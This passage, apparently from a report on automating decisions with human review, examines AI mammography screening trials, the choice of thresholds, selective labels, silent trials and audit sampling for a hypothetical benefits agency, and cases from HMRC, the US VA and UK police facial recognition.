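In the AI group, 3,959 scans were suspicious enough for an alert. Radiologists had judged 2,233 of these scans normal, so they were shown an alert for each. They accepted 1,077 of the alerts, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues believe that screening would otherwise have missed all 204 cancers, although the other radiologist reading the scan might have caught some. There may be more cancers among the 1,156 scans whose alerts were rejected, but only follow-up can reveal them.

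The results for scans tagged "normal" give a good idea of what radiologists add by reading low-risk scans. Among 154,891 tagged scans in the AI group, radiologists recalled 1,905 women and found 20 cancers. That is about 95 recalls per cancer, compared with about six among the other scans. They spent a median of 16 seconds on each tagged scan, 30 seconds on scans with no tag or alert, and 99 seconds on those with an alert. Given what experiments show about automation bias, the tag may also have led them to overlook cancers. The study doesn't yet have the data on interval cancers that would show how many.

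Eisemann and colleagues then calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged scans. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls 15% lower. They estimated that this would have reduced the workload by 56.7%, based on the number of scans rather than reading time. In the AI group, 59.4% of scans were tagged, and readers spent an average of 39 seconds on each, compared with 67 seconds on each of the others. Leaving the tagged scans unread would therefore have saved about 46% of the reading time.

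The main weakness is that radiologists chose when to use the system. Some preferred it for scans with a "normal" tag and went back to their usual software for difficult ones, partly because the new viewer at first couldn't zoom in on all four images at once. This left more cancer in the control group. After statistical adjustment, cancer detection was 17.6% higher with AI (6.7 per 1,000 against 5.7). Recalls were slightly lower with AI after adjustment (37.4 per 1,000 against 38.3), but higher before it (44.5 against 38.4). The adjustment may well be right, and it held up in several checks, but the claim that AI didn't increase recalls depends on it. MASAI's results don't need this kind of correction.

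### AITIC: scans that nobody reads

The Spanish AITIC trial went further by letting AI clear low-risk scans without human reading. Two radiologists read the others with AI support. The researchers applied this strategy and standard double reading in parallel to the same 31,301 women, so differences between groups of women can't explain the result.

*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that the AI strategy cut radiologists' work by 63.6% and raised detection by 15.2%, from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. But recalls rose by 14.8%, and the recall rate did not meet the test for non-inferiority. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports that the recall rate rose from 4.8% to 5.5% but wrongly says that it achieved non-inferiority. Detection and recalls rose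 with ordinary digital mammography and stayed stable with tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional picture of the breast. Only the saving in work was similar for both, although Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* says that the results were consistent across both types of scan.

AITIC and MASAI used the same version of Transpara, so something else must explain their different recall results. The Spanish service recalled more than twice as many women as the Swedish one to begin with, and the two trials used the scores differently.

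Anyone who copies AITIC has to decide how low a score must be before a scan can go unread. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, worked through the choice on 114,229 past mammograms from San Francisco, using an open-source model called Mirai:

| Highest score left unread | Share of scans unread | Cancers lost that radiologists had caught | False positives avoided |
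|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 36% | 30 | 2,444 |
| 0.20 | 75% | 141 | 5,803 |

Moving from the lower threshold to the higher one avoids about 400 readings and 30 false positives for each additional cancer missed. Bernstein and colleagues call 0.20 mathematically optimal because it gives the highest Youden index. But as in the fraud example, the base rate in effect sets that index's cost ratio. Choosing a threshold by the index therefore means counting one unread cancer as no worse than reading 131 healthy scans, about two hours of a radiologist's work, and few hospitals would accept that if asked directly.

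They chose 0.05 because they assumed that radiologists with fewer scans to read would find 30% of the cancers they now miss in the remaining scans, enough to make up for the 30 cancers lost. The 30% is only an illustration. AITIC offers some support for the general idea, since detection rose even though nobody read the low-risk scans. However, AI support during the remaining readings probably contributed to the rise too.

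### GEMINI: one extra review and 17 possible workflows

In the GEMINI study in Aberdeen, two radiologists or other trained readers examined every scan as usual, without seeing the AI's result. If they cleared a woman whose scan the AI had flagged for recall, two or three senior readers reviewed the scan. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening in multiple workflow settings* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,345 of 10,889 women had this extra review. The senior readers recalled 55 of them and found 11 cancers.

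The readers dismissed the other 1,290, and 63% of all the extra reviews took 30 seconds or less. They often had a good reason to dismiss a case, though such short reviews could suggest that they were dismissing cases automatically. In more than half of the dismissals, the woman's earlier mammograms showed no notable change, and the software didn't take earlier mammograms into account.

Only the extra review was used in live screening. de Vries and colleagues used the stored AI opinions to simulate other arrangements, for a total of 17 workflows. In their preferred one, the software also replaced the second reader whenever its opinion matched the first reader's decision not to recall a woman. This would have found 10.4% more cancers with about the same number of recalls. It would have cut the number of readings by 31% if one person did each extra review, or by 19% if three did. Another workflow,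 without the extra review, would have cut readings by 44% but missed one cancer that normal reading caught. Simulations like these assume that people read the same way however the work is organised.

The study also ran into several problems that a service would face in practice. An old coding error timed out sessions after 30 minutes of inactivity, so 4,992 women's images never reached the software. The software couldn't read another 1,260 women's images because they fell outside its intended use. The vendor had recommended recalibrating the system beforehand, but there wasn't time, and it flagged 14.6% of scans, compared with 13.0% in an earlier study at the same site. There are no interval cancer results yet.

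### What an extra cancer found costs in false positives

The false positives that came with each extra cancer varied a great deal:

| Change | Extra cancers found | Extra false positives | False positives per extra cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI, AI support instead of two readers | 76 | 7 | 0.1 |
| PRAIM, accepted alerts | 204 | 337 | 1.7 |
| GEMINI, extra review | 11 | 44 | 4 |
| AITIC, AI strategy instead of two readers | About 30 | About 190 | About 6 |

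The MASAI figure is imprecise, because the trial is compatible with anything from about 9% fewer false positives to 11% more. AITIC's extra recalls may still be justified by the extra cancers found. Ordinary double reading in Germany produces nearly six false positives for every cancer found, and most people would probably accept six needless recalls to find a dangerous cancer early. The non-inferiority test for recalls doesn't include the benefit of the extra recalls, so, like any cap on one kind of error, it can reject a change that lowers the total cost of errors. The argument for accepting more recalls is weaker if many of the extra cancers are harmless, which AITIC's headline figures can't show.

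Human reviewers can also overrule the software when it is right. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* describes a study of 50,000 British women whose later health was already known, in which 22 readers settled disagreements. The readers corrected many of the AI's false alarms, but they also overruled it on some women who were later diagnosed with interval cancers or with cancers found at the next screening round.

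### Why older studies show smaller gains

*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) combined 13 studies covering about a million scans. When AI decided how many people, if any, should read a scan, detection was about the same as with standard reading, recalls fell by 11%, and first readings fell by 44% to 70%. When AI replaced the second reader, detection was again about the same, but the effect on recalls was unclear. The estimate was 12% more recalls, with a range from 10% fewer to 39% more. Someone also has to settle each disagreement between the radiologist and the software, which can offset the time saved on reading.

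These results look less impressive on cancers than those of the newer studies and better on recalls than AITIC's, probably because almost all of the 13 studies were simulations on past scans. If only the software flagged a woman, nobody had recalled her at the time, so a cancer it spotted early might not appear in the records. The simulations also reuse radiologists' old decisions, so they count the recalls avoided by leaving scans unread but miss any extra recalls radiologists might make because they know the remaining scans are riskier. Sossavi and colleagues' search ended in January 2024, too early to include PRAIM, AITIC, GEMINI or the final MASAI results.

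### Routing by risk and routing by uncertainty

MASAI and AITIC routed scans by risk, giving more human attention to those more likely to show cancer. Abstention rules such as Chow's route by uncertainty, so people review the cases where the software's prediction is least certain. The two approaches differ most for scans that the software rates as almost certain to show cancer. An uncertainty rule lets the software recall the woman without human review, whereas MASAI's rule sends the scan to two radiologists. In the terms used for the benefits agency, MASAI extended the review band up to 1.

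*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) proposed an uncertainty rule called decision referral. The software handles the scans it classifies with high confidence, whether as normal or suspicious, and refers the others to a radiologist. PRAIM grew out of this idea and used software from the same company, Vara. But two people still read every scan in PRAIM, so the study tested the software's tags and alerts and only calculated the effect of automation.

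A Dutch team led by Sarah Verboom separated risk from uncertainty more fully, using software that gave each scan a probability of cancer and a measure of the uncertainty in that probability. According to RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), the software could decide 38% of scans alone while cancer detection and recall rates stayed about the same as with two radiologists. It distinguished scans with cancer from those without better when uncertainty was low (an AUROC of 0.96) than when it was high (0.87).

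In one of the team's cases, the software would have cleared a 67-year-old woman with cancer, but its uncertainty score was high, so her scan would have gone to radiologists, both of whom had recalled her. The software would also have cleared a 52-year-old woman with an in situ cancer, and because the uncertainty score was low, no radiologist would have seen her scan. Hers was the only cancer found at screening that the AI would have missed under this rule.

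The team used 41,469 past scans, half of them to set the thresholds, so this is much weaker evidence than a trial. The software would also have made about 19% of the recall decisions without a radiologist, and Verboom notes that most women want at least one to read their scan. None of these studies directly compared the two kinds of routing on women attending screening. MASAI is therefore good evidence for giving low-risk cases less human attention, but it provides little evidence on whether software can detect its own mistakes. None of the live studies tested full deferral, in which the system predicts which reader would do better on a given scan.

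### Fields with slower feedback, or none

As in a screening service, nearly all of a benefits agency's cases are negative, so it can save a lot of work by spending less time on the safest ones. AITIC is the closer comparison, though, because most agencies don't have two caseworkers read every claim. Removing one reader would usually leave nobody to review the claim, whereas in Sweden a second reader remained.

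The agency would also find it much harder to learn what it had missed. Women with interval cancers become ill or find a lump, and the registry records the diagnosis. But if the agency paid its 9,330 cleared claims unread, the 20 frauds among them would probably never be discovered. It could truthfully report less work and a steady number of frauds caught while missed frauds doubled. Banks soon learn which of their borrowers default, but not which of the people they refused would have repaid. Parole outcomes may take years to appear, and a board that keeps someone in prison can't observe what that person would have done outside.

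A recalled woman also gets more tests before anyone treats her. The equivalent at the agency is a letter asking for evidence while payments continue. If the agency stopped payments because of a flag alone, MASAI's low rate of false positives would not indicate how much harm false flags caused.

Unlike tumours, fraudsters can also adapt to a screening threshold. If people learn that no one reads claims under a certain amount, some will start claiming just under it, and an error rate measured before launch will soon be too low.

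## Testing the design before launch and auditing it afterwards

If caseworkers check only the 670 flagged claims, the agency will have no record of the 20 frauds its screen misses, and the screen will appear to catch every fraud. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, in which an organisation learns the truth about a case only if an earlier decision led someone to check it.

The parole boards and banks in the previous section have the same problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites findings that testing lending models only on approved applicants gives a misleading picture of their accuracy for all applicants. Medical researchers have studied a similar problem since at least 1983 under the name verification bias, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026). Doctors order the definitive test for only some patients,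 so the tested patients aren't typical.

The problem gets worse when the agency retrains its model. If the agency treats every cleared claim as valid, the 20 missed frauds will be labelled valid in the training data, and the next model will clear similar claims with more confidence. Training only on flagged claims avoids these false labels, but 27% of flagged claims are fraudulent, so the new model would overstate the risk of ordinary claims. Its training data would also include none of the frauds that the old model missed.

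Statistical corrections depend on conditions that often fail. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives exact estimates only if the choice of cases to check depended on recorded information alone and every kind of case had some chance of being checked. The first condition fails if a judge acts on things the records omit, and the second fails if a screen never refers low-scoring claims. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, propose filling some of the gaps with experts' decisions in cases where experts consistently decide the same way, which helps only if the experts are right.

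Another option is to let the system decide only where it can't be wrong. The most cautious method in *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues, 2026) answers a question by itself only if the question lies between earlier ones that an expert answered the same way. It makes no mistakes if the expert is always right and the questions sharing an answer form a region without dents or holes. Fraudulent claims scattered among ordinary ones would violate the second condition. A simpler solution for the agency is to check some cleared claims at random.

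### Why appeals miss most errors

Suppose the agency stopped payment on all 670 flagged claims, and 7% of the 490 honest claimants appealed, roughly the share of fraud findings that Michigan's claimants settled on appeal. The agency would receive 34 appeals and might conclude that 5% of its stops were wrong, although the true figure is 73%.

Of the claimants whose Child Benefit HMRC suspended in the 2025 rollout of its travel-data scheme, 14,156 turned out to be eligible or dropped out after the employment check. By April 2026 HMRC had paid compensation to only 51 people, £3,200 in all. When the National Audit Office asked about claimants' experience, HMRC pointed to the low level of complaints and compensation.

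Telephone calls gave a better warning than complaints. The calls HMRC handled each week rose from the equivalent of 4% of open enquiries in mid-September 2025 to 19% by early November, although complaints about Child Benefit as a whole hadn't risen. An agency should watch for a sudden increase in calls or appeals, but it can infer very little about its error rate from a low number.

### Silent trials

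In a silent trial, the system scores live cases but nobody acts on the scores. The organisation goes on deciding cases as before, then checks the decisions the system would have made against what turned out to be true.

*The silent trial* describes a clinical model whose AUROC was 0.90 on past data but fell to 0.50, no better than guessing, on live data in the first silent trial. This failure harmed no patients. After the team dealt with changes in the data and added relevant inputs, the model reached 0.85 on the first trial's data and 0.91 in a second silent trial. The second result is more convincing because the team had used the first trial to fix the model.

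The benefits agency could run its screen silently on 10,000 claims and have caseworkers investigate a random 1,000, whatever their scores. On average they would find 18 frauds that the screen had flagged, two that it had missed, and 49 valid claims that it had flagged. The agency can then apply its cost matrix:

49 × $9,000 + 2 × $1,000 = $443,000 per 1,000 claims, if the software stopped every flagged claim.

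Paying all 1,000 claims would cost $20,000, and the agency would learn that automatic stops are a terrible idea without stopping anyone's money. Checking all 1,000 at $200 each would cost $200,000, but the agency could detect a gap this wide with fewer claims. A random sample of 100 would have a 99% chance of including at least one wrongly flagged claim. Stopping that one claim would cost as much as missing nine frauds, and 100 claims contain only about two.

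Silent trials are still fairly rare in medicine. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 studies from 2015 to 2025 that met its criteria, but no formal guidelines and little agreement on terms. The leader of the project behind the review wants silent trials to become mandatory, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*. However, *TRIAGE* points out that a trial can show how the output changes people's decisions only if they see it. The agency would therefore need to follow its silent trial with a small live one, to measure automation bias and how long reviews take.

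#### What HMRC's pilot could have shown

HMRC's 2024 pilot suspended 3,656 payments, so it wasn't silent, but it produced evidence of a fault that HMRC missed. People who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home through Dublin looked as if they had never returned. HMRC's Jonathan Athow said the pilot had probably covered only 140 Northern Irish cases, which may have been too few to reveal the fault, according to PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026).

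That explanation is hard to accept. The Detail's *HMRC rolled out anti-fraud system despite pilot showing almost 80% error rate* reports that the pilot flagged 129 families in Northern Ireland, of whom only 28 had left. If the share who had left had matched the pilot's overall rate of 54%, the number would have been about 70, and chance would almost never produce a gap that big. The sample was large enough to reveal the problem, but only if someone looked at Northern Ireland separately.

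HMRC also launched a different design from the one it had tested. Besides moving the employment check, it sent people who had travelled to most European countries an untested form with more than 70 questions. The travel data also unintentionally covered five years instead of 12 months. The share of claimants matched had stayed about the same, so HMRC noticed the change only after the rollout had begun. A pilot's error rates apply to the process it tested, so the agency should repeat at least a short trial after any change that affects who gets flagged or what happens to them.

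### How many cleared claims to check

After launch, the agency needs an audit sample, meaning cases drawn at random from those the system decided alone and checked by people to estimate its error rate. The screen clears 9,330 claims, of which 20 (0.21%) are fraudulent. The chance that a random sample of 1,000 contains no fraud is

(1 − 0.0021)^1,000 ≈ 12%.

So about one audit in eight would find nothing (nearer one in ten if all 1,000 come from this one batch), and a manager could easily report that the screen misses no fraud.

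If *n* random cases contain no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3 ÷ *n*. This limit is the error rate *p* at which a sample of *n* cases would have only a 5% chance of containing no errors. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who had yet to see a particular complication, for samples of more than 30. A sample of 1,000 cases without errors therefore shows only that the rate is probably below 0.3%, or 28 missed frauds. To show that it is below 1 in 1,000, the agency would need about 3,000 cases without errors.

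At $200 each, those checks would cost $600,000, and the missed frauds cost only $20,000. The agency shouldn't pay for that much precision, because it would make the same decisions whether the fraud rate among cleared claims was 0.1% or 0.2%. Even a faultless review is worthwhile only for claims with at least a 20% chance of fraud. The agency just needs a warning if the rate rises a lot. It could check 100 cleared claims from each batch, for $20,000 a batch, and pool the results from the last ten batches.

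It should also decide in advance what result would count as a warning. With 20 missed frauds per batch, a pooled sample of 1,000 would contain about two on average and six or more only about 2% of the time, so six would be a reasonable trigger. But if the number of missed frauds doubled, the sample would reach six only about a quarter of the time, so an audit of this size could detect a collapse in performance but would often miss a gradual decline.

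### Checking more where errors cost more

A purely random sample spends most of its checks on cases where a mistake would cost little. Suppose 1,330 of the cleared claims are large, averaging $4,000, and the other 8,000 average $500. The agency could check half of the large claims (665) and one in 20 of the small ones (400). It then has to reweight the results, because each fraud found among the large claims stands for two, and each one among the small claims stands for 20:

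estimated errors in a group = errors found × (cases in the group ÷ cases checked).

If the caseworkers find one fraud in each group, the agency would estimate that it missed 22 frauds, costing 2 × $4,000 + 20 × $500 = $18,000. Without the weights, it would treat large claims as far more common than they are and estimate the cost at about $39,000.

When groups have similar error rates and cost the same to check, sampling each group in proportion to its size multiplied by the cost of an error in that group gives the most precise estimate of the total cost of errors. Here, about 57% of the checks should go to large claims. Every group needs some checks, even if it looks safe, because otherwise its errors will go undetected.

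### An audit of automated benefit grants

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) uses software to grant monthly payments to the survivors of veterans who died because of their service. The software applies fixed rules to scanned documents. If a claim passes every rule, the VA can pay it without anyone reading it. Claims that the software can't grant go to staff.

The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) covers 8,488 automated grants from September 2023 to August 2024. Early tests had suggested that claims involving high blood pressure were riskier, so the auditors checked 80 of the 1,003 claims that involved it and 80 of the other 7,485. Each sampled claim represented about 13 claims in the first group and about 94 in the second.

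The auditors found nine payment errors. After reweighting, they estimated 418 errors, about 5% of grants, with a 90% confidence interval from 124 to 713. Because the range was so wide, they used cautious lower limits as their headline figures, reporting errors in at least 2% of decisions and at least $2.7 million in improper payments. The central estimate of improper payments was $6.7 million, so anyone who takes 2% as the error rate will probably be too optimistic.

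The auditors also found that nearly all the decisions or letters broke legal requirements, for example by failing to list the evidence. The department's quality checks had missed this because they mainly tested whether the software had followed its rules and reached the right outcome. An analyst had reported the missing evidence in April 2020, but staff closed the report the same month without acting on it. Auditors can't find faults in the software's rules if they take those rules as given, so they need to decide each case afresh.

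The department kept the software running. It had revised its checklist by July 2026, but the VA Office of Inspector General still lists its main recommendation, to fix the automation itself, as open.

### A police threshold that went up and came down

British police can use facial recognition software to compare a suspect's photograph with about 19 million custody images. In September 2024, police chiefs learned from a test by the National Physical Laboratory that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The chiefs raised the threshold for a possible match enough to reduce the bias significantly. The share of searches that returned any possible match fell from 56% to 14%, and forces complained about losing leads. The chiefs reversed the change the next month, Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased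 facial recognition technology*.

The laboratory found false positive rates of 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people, according to DIGIT. Trained staff look at every possible match before an investigator uses it, and the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) describes this as a safeguard against the bias. But inspectors found in 2026 that investigators didn't always corroborate matches before acting on them, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*.

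Police make about 25,000 searches a month, so the higher threshold would have removed possible matches from roughly 10,500 of them. Whether that was too many depends on how many of the lost matches were correct and how much harm the wrong ones would have done. The forces probably couldn't have worked this out, since the inspectors found that they often lacked the information to judge how well they used the system. The forces also gained the leads, while much of the harm fell on the people wrongly matched. If the chiefs had agreed beforehand what evidence would justify lowering the threshold again, the complaints alone wouldn't have been enough.

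### When to reset the thresholds

The agency should recalculate after any of five kinds of change. The review bands below are for the caseworker who wrongly stops 5% of valid claims and misses 20% of frauds, unless the table gives different rates.

| Change | How the agency would notice | Example of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Random checks of all claims | If fraud falls from 2% to 0.5%, the threshold without review rises from 0.90 to 0.973 on the old scores |
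| Costs | A new penalty, benefit rate or appeals process | If a missed fraud costs $2,000, a faultless reviewer's band starts at 0.10 instead of 0.20 |
| Model version | The supplier's notice, or a shift in scores | Unknown until the new version has run silently beside the old one |
| Reviewer error | Second investigations and seeded test cases | If wrongful stops rise to 10% of valid claims, the band moves from 0.52–0.954 to 0.65–0.952 |
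| Queue length | Waiting times | If each review displaces another worth $200, the band narrows to 0.68–0.931 |

Calibration can also drift without any of these, so the audit should compare scores with outcomes as well as count errors.

### Who can stop the system

HMRC had nobody in overall charge of its travel-data scheme. At a workshop in May 2025, staff agreed to move the employment check, and they told the National Audit Office that they had felt empowered to do so. HMRC realised around mid-October that it had to act, but it opened 5,240 more enquiries in the week starting 20 October, the most in any week. It stopped opening new ones at the end of the month. An internal audit followed in December.

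When HMRC restarted in March 2026, it limited itself to 50 new enquiries a week and had a separate team check how staff handled every case. It moved to about 100 a week in late April. It estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million, less than the £128 million it had expected for the year, partly because the halt left it with fewer enquiries.

The benefits agency should name one person who can halt the screen without asking permission, and that person shouldn't be the manager whose targets depend on the savings. Caseworkers and the appeals team should also be able to pause it if they see a cluster of similar mistakes. Restarting the screen or loosening a threshold should require new evidence from an audit or a silent trial.

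The agency also has to decide how to treat claimants during a halt. If it pays every claim, each batch of 10,000 costs $200,000, compared with $154,000 when caseworkers review every flag without error. A halt therefore adds at most $46,000 per batch, about the cost of five wrongful stops.
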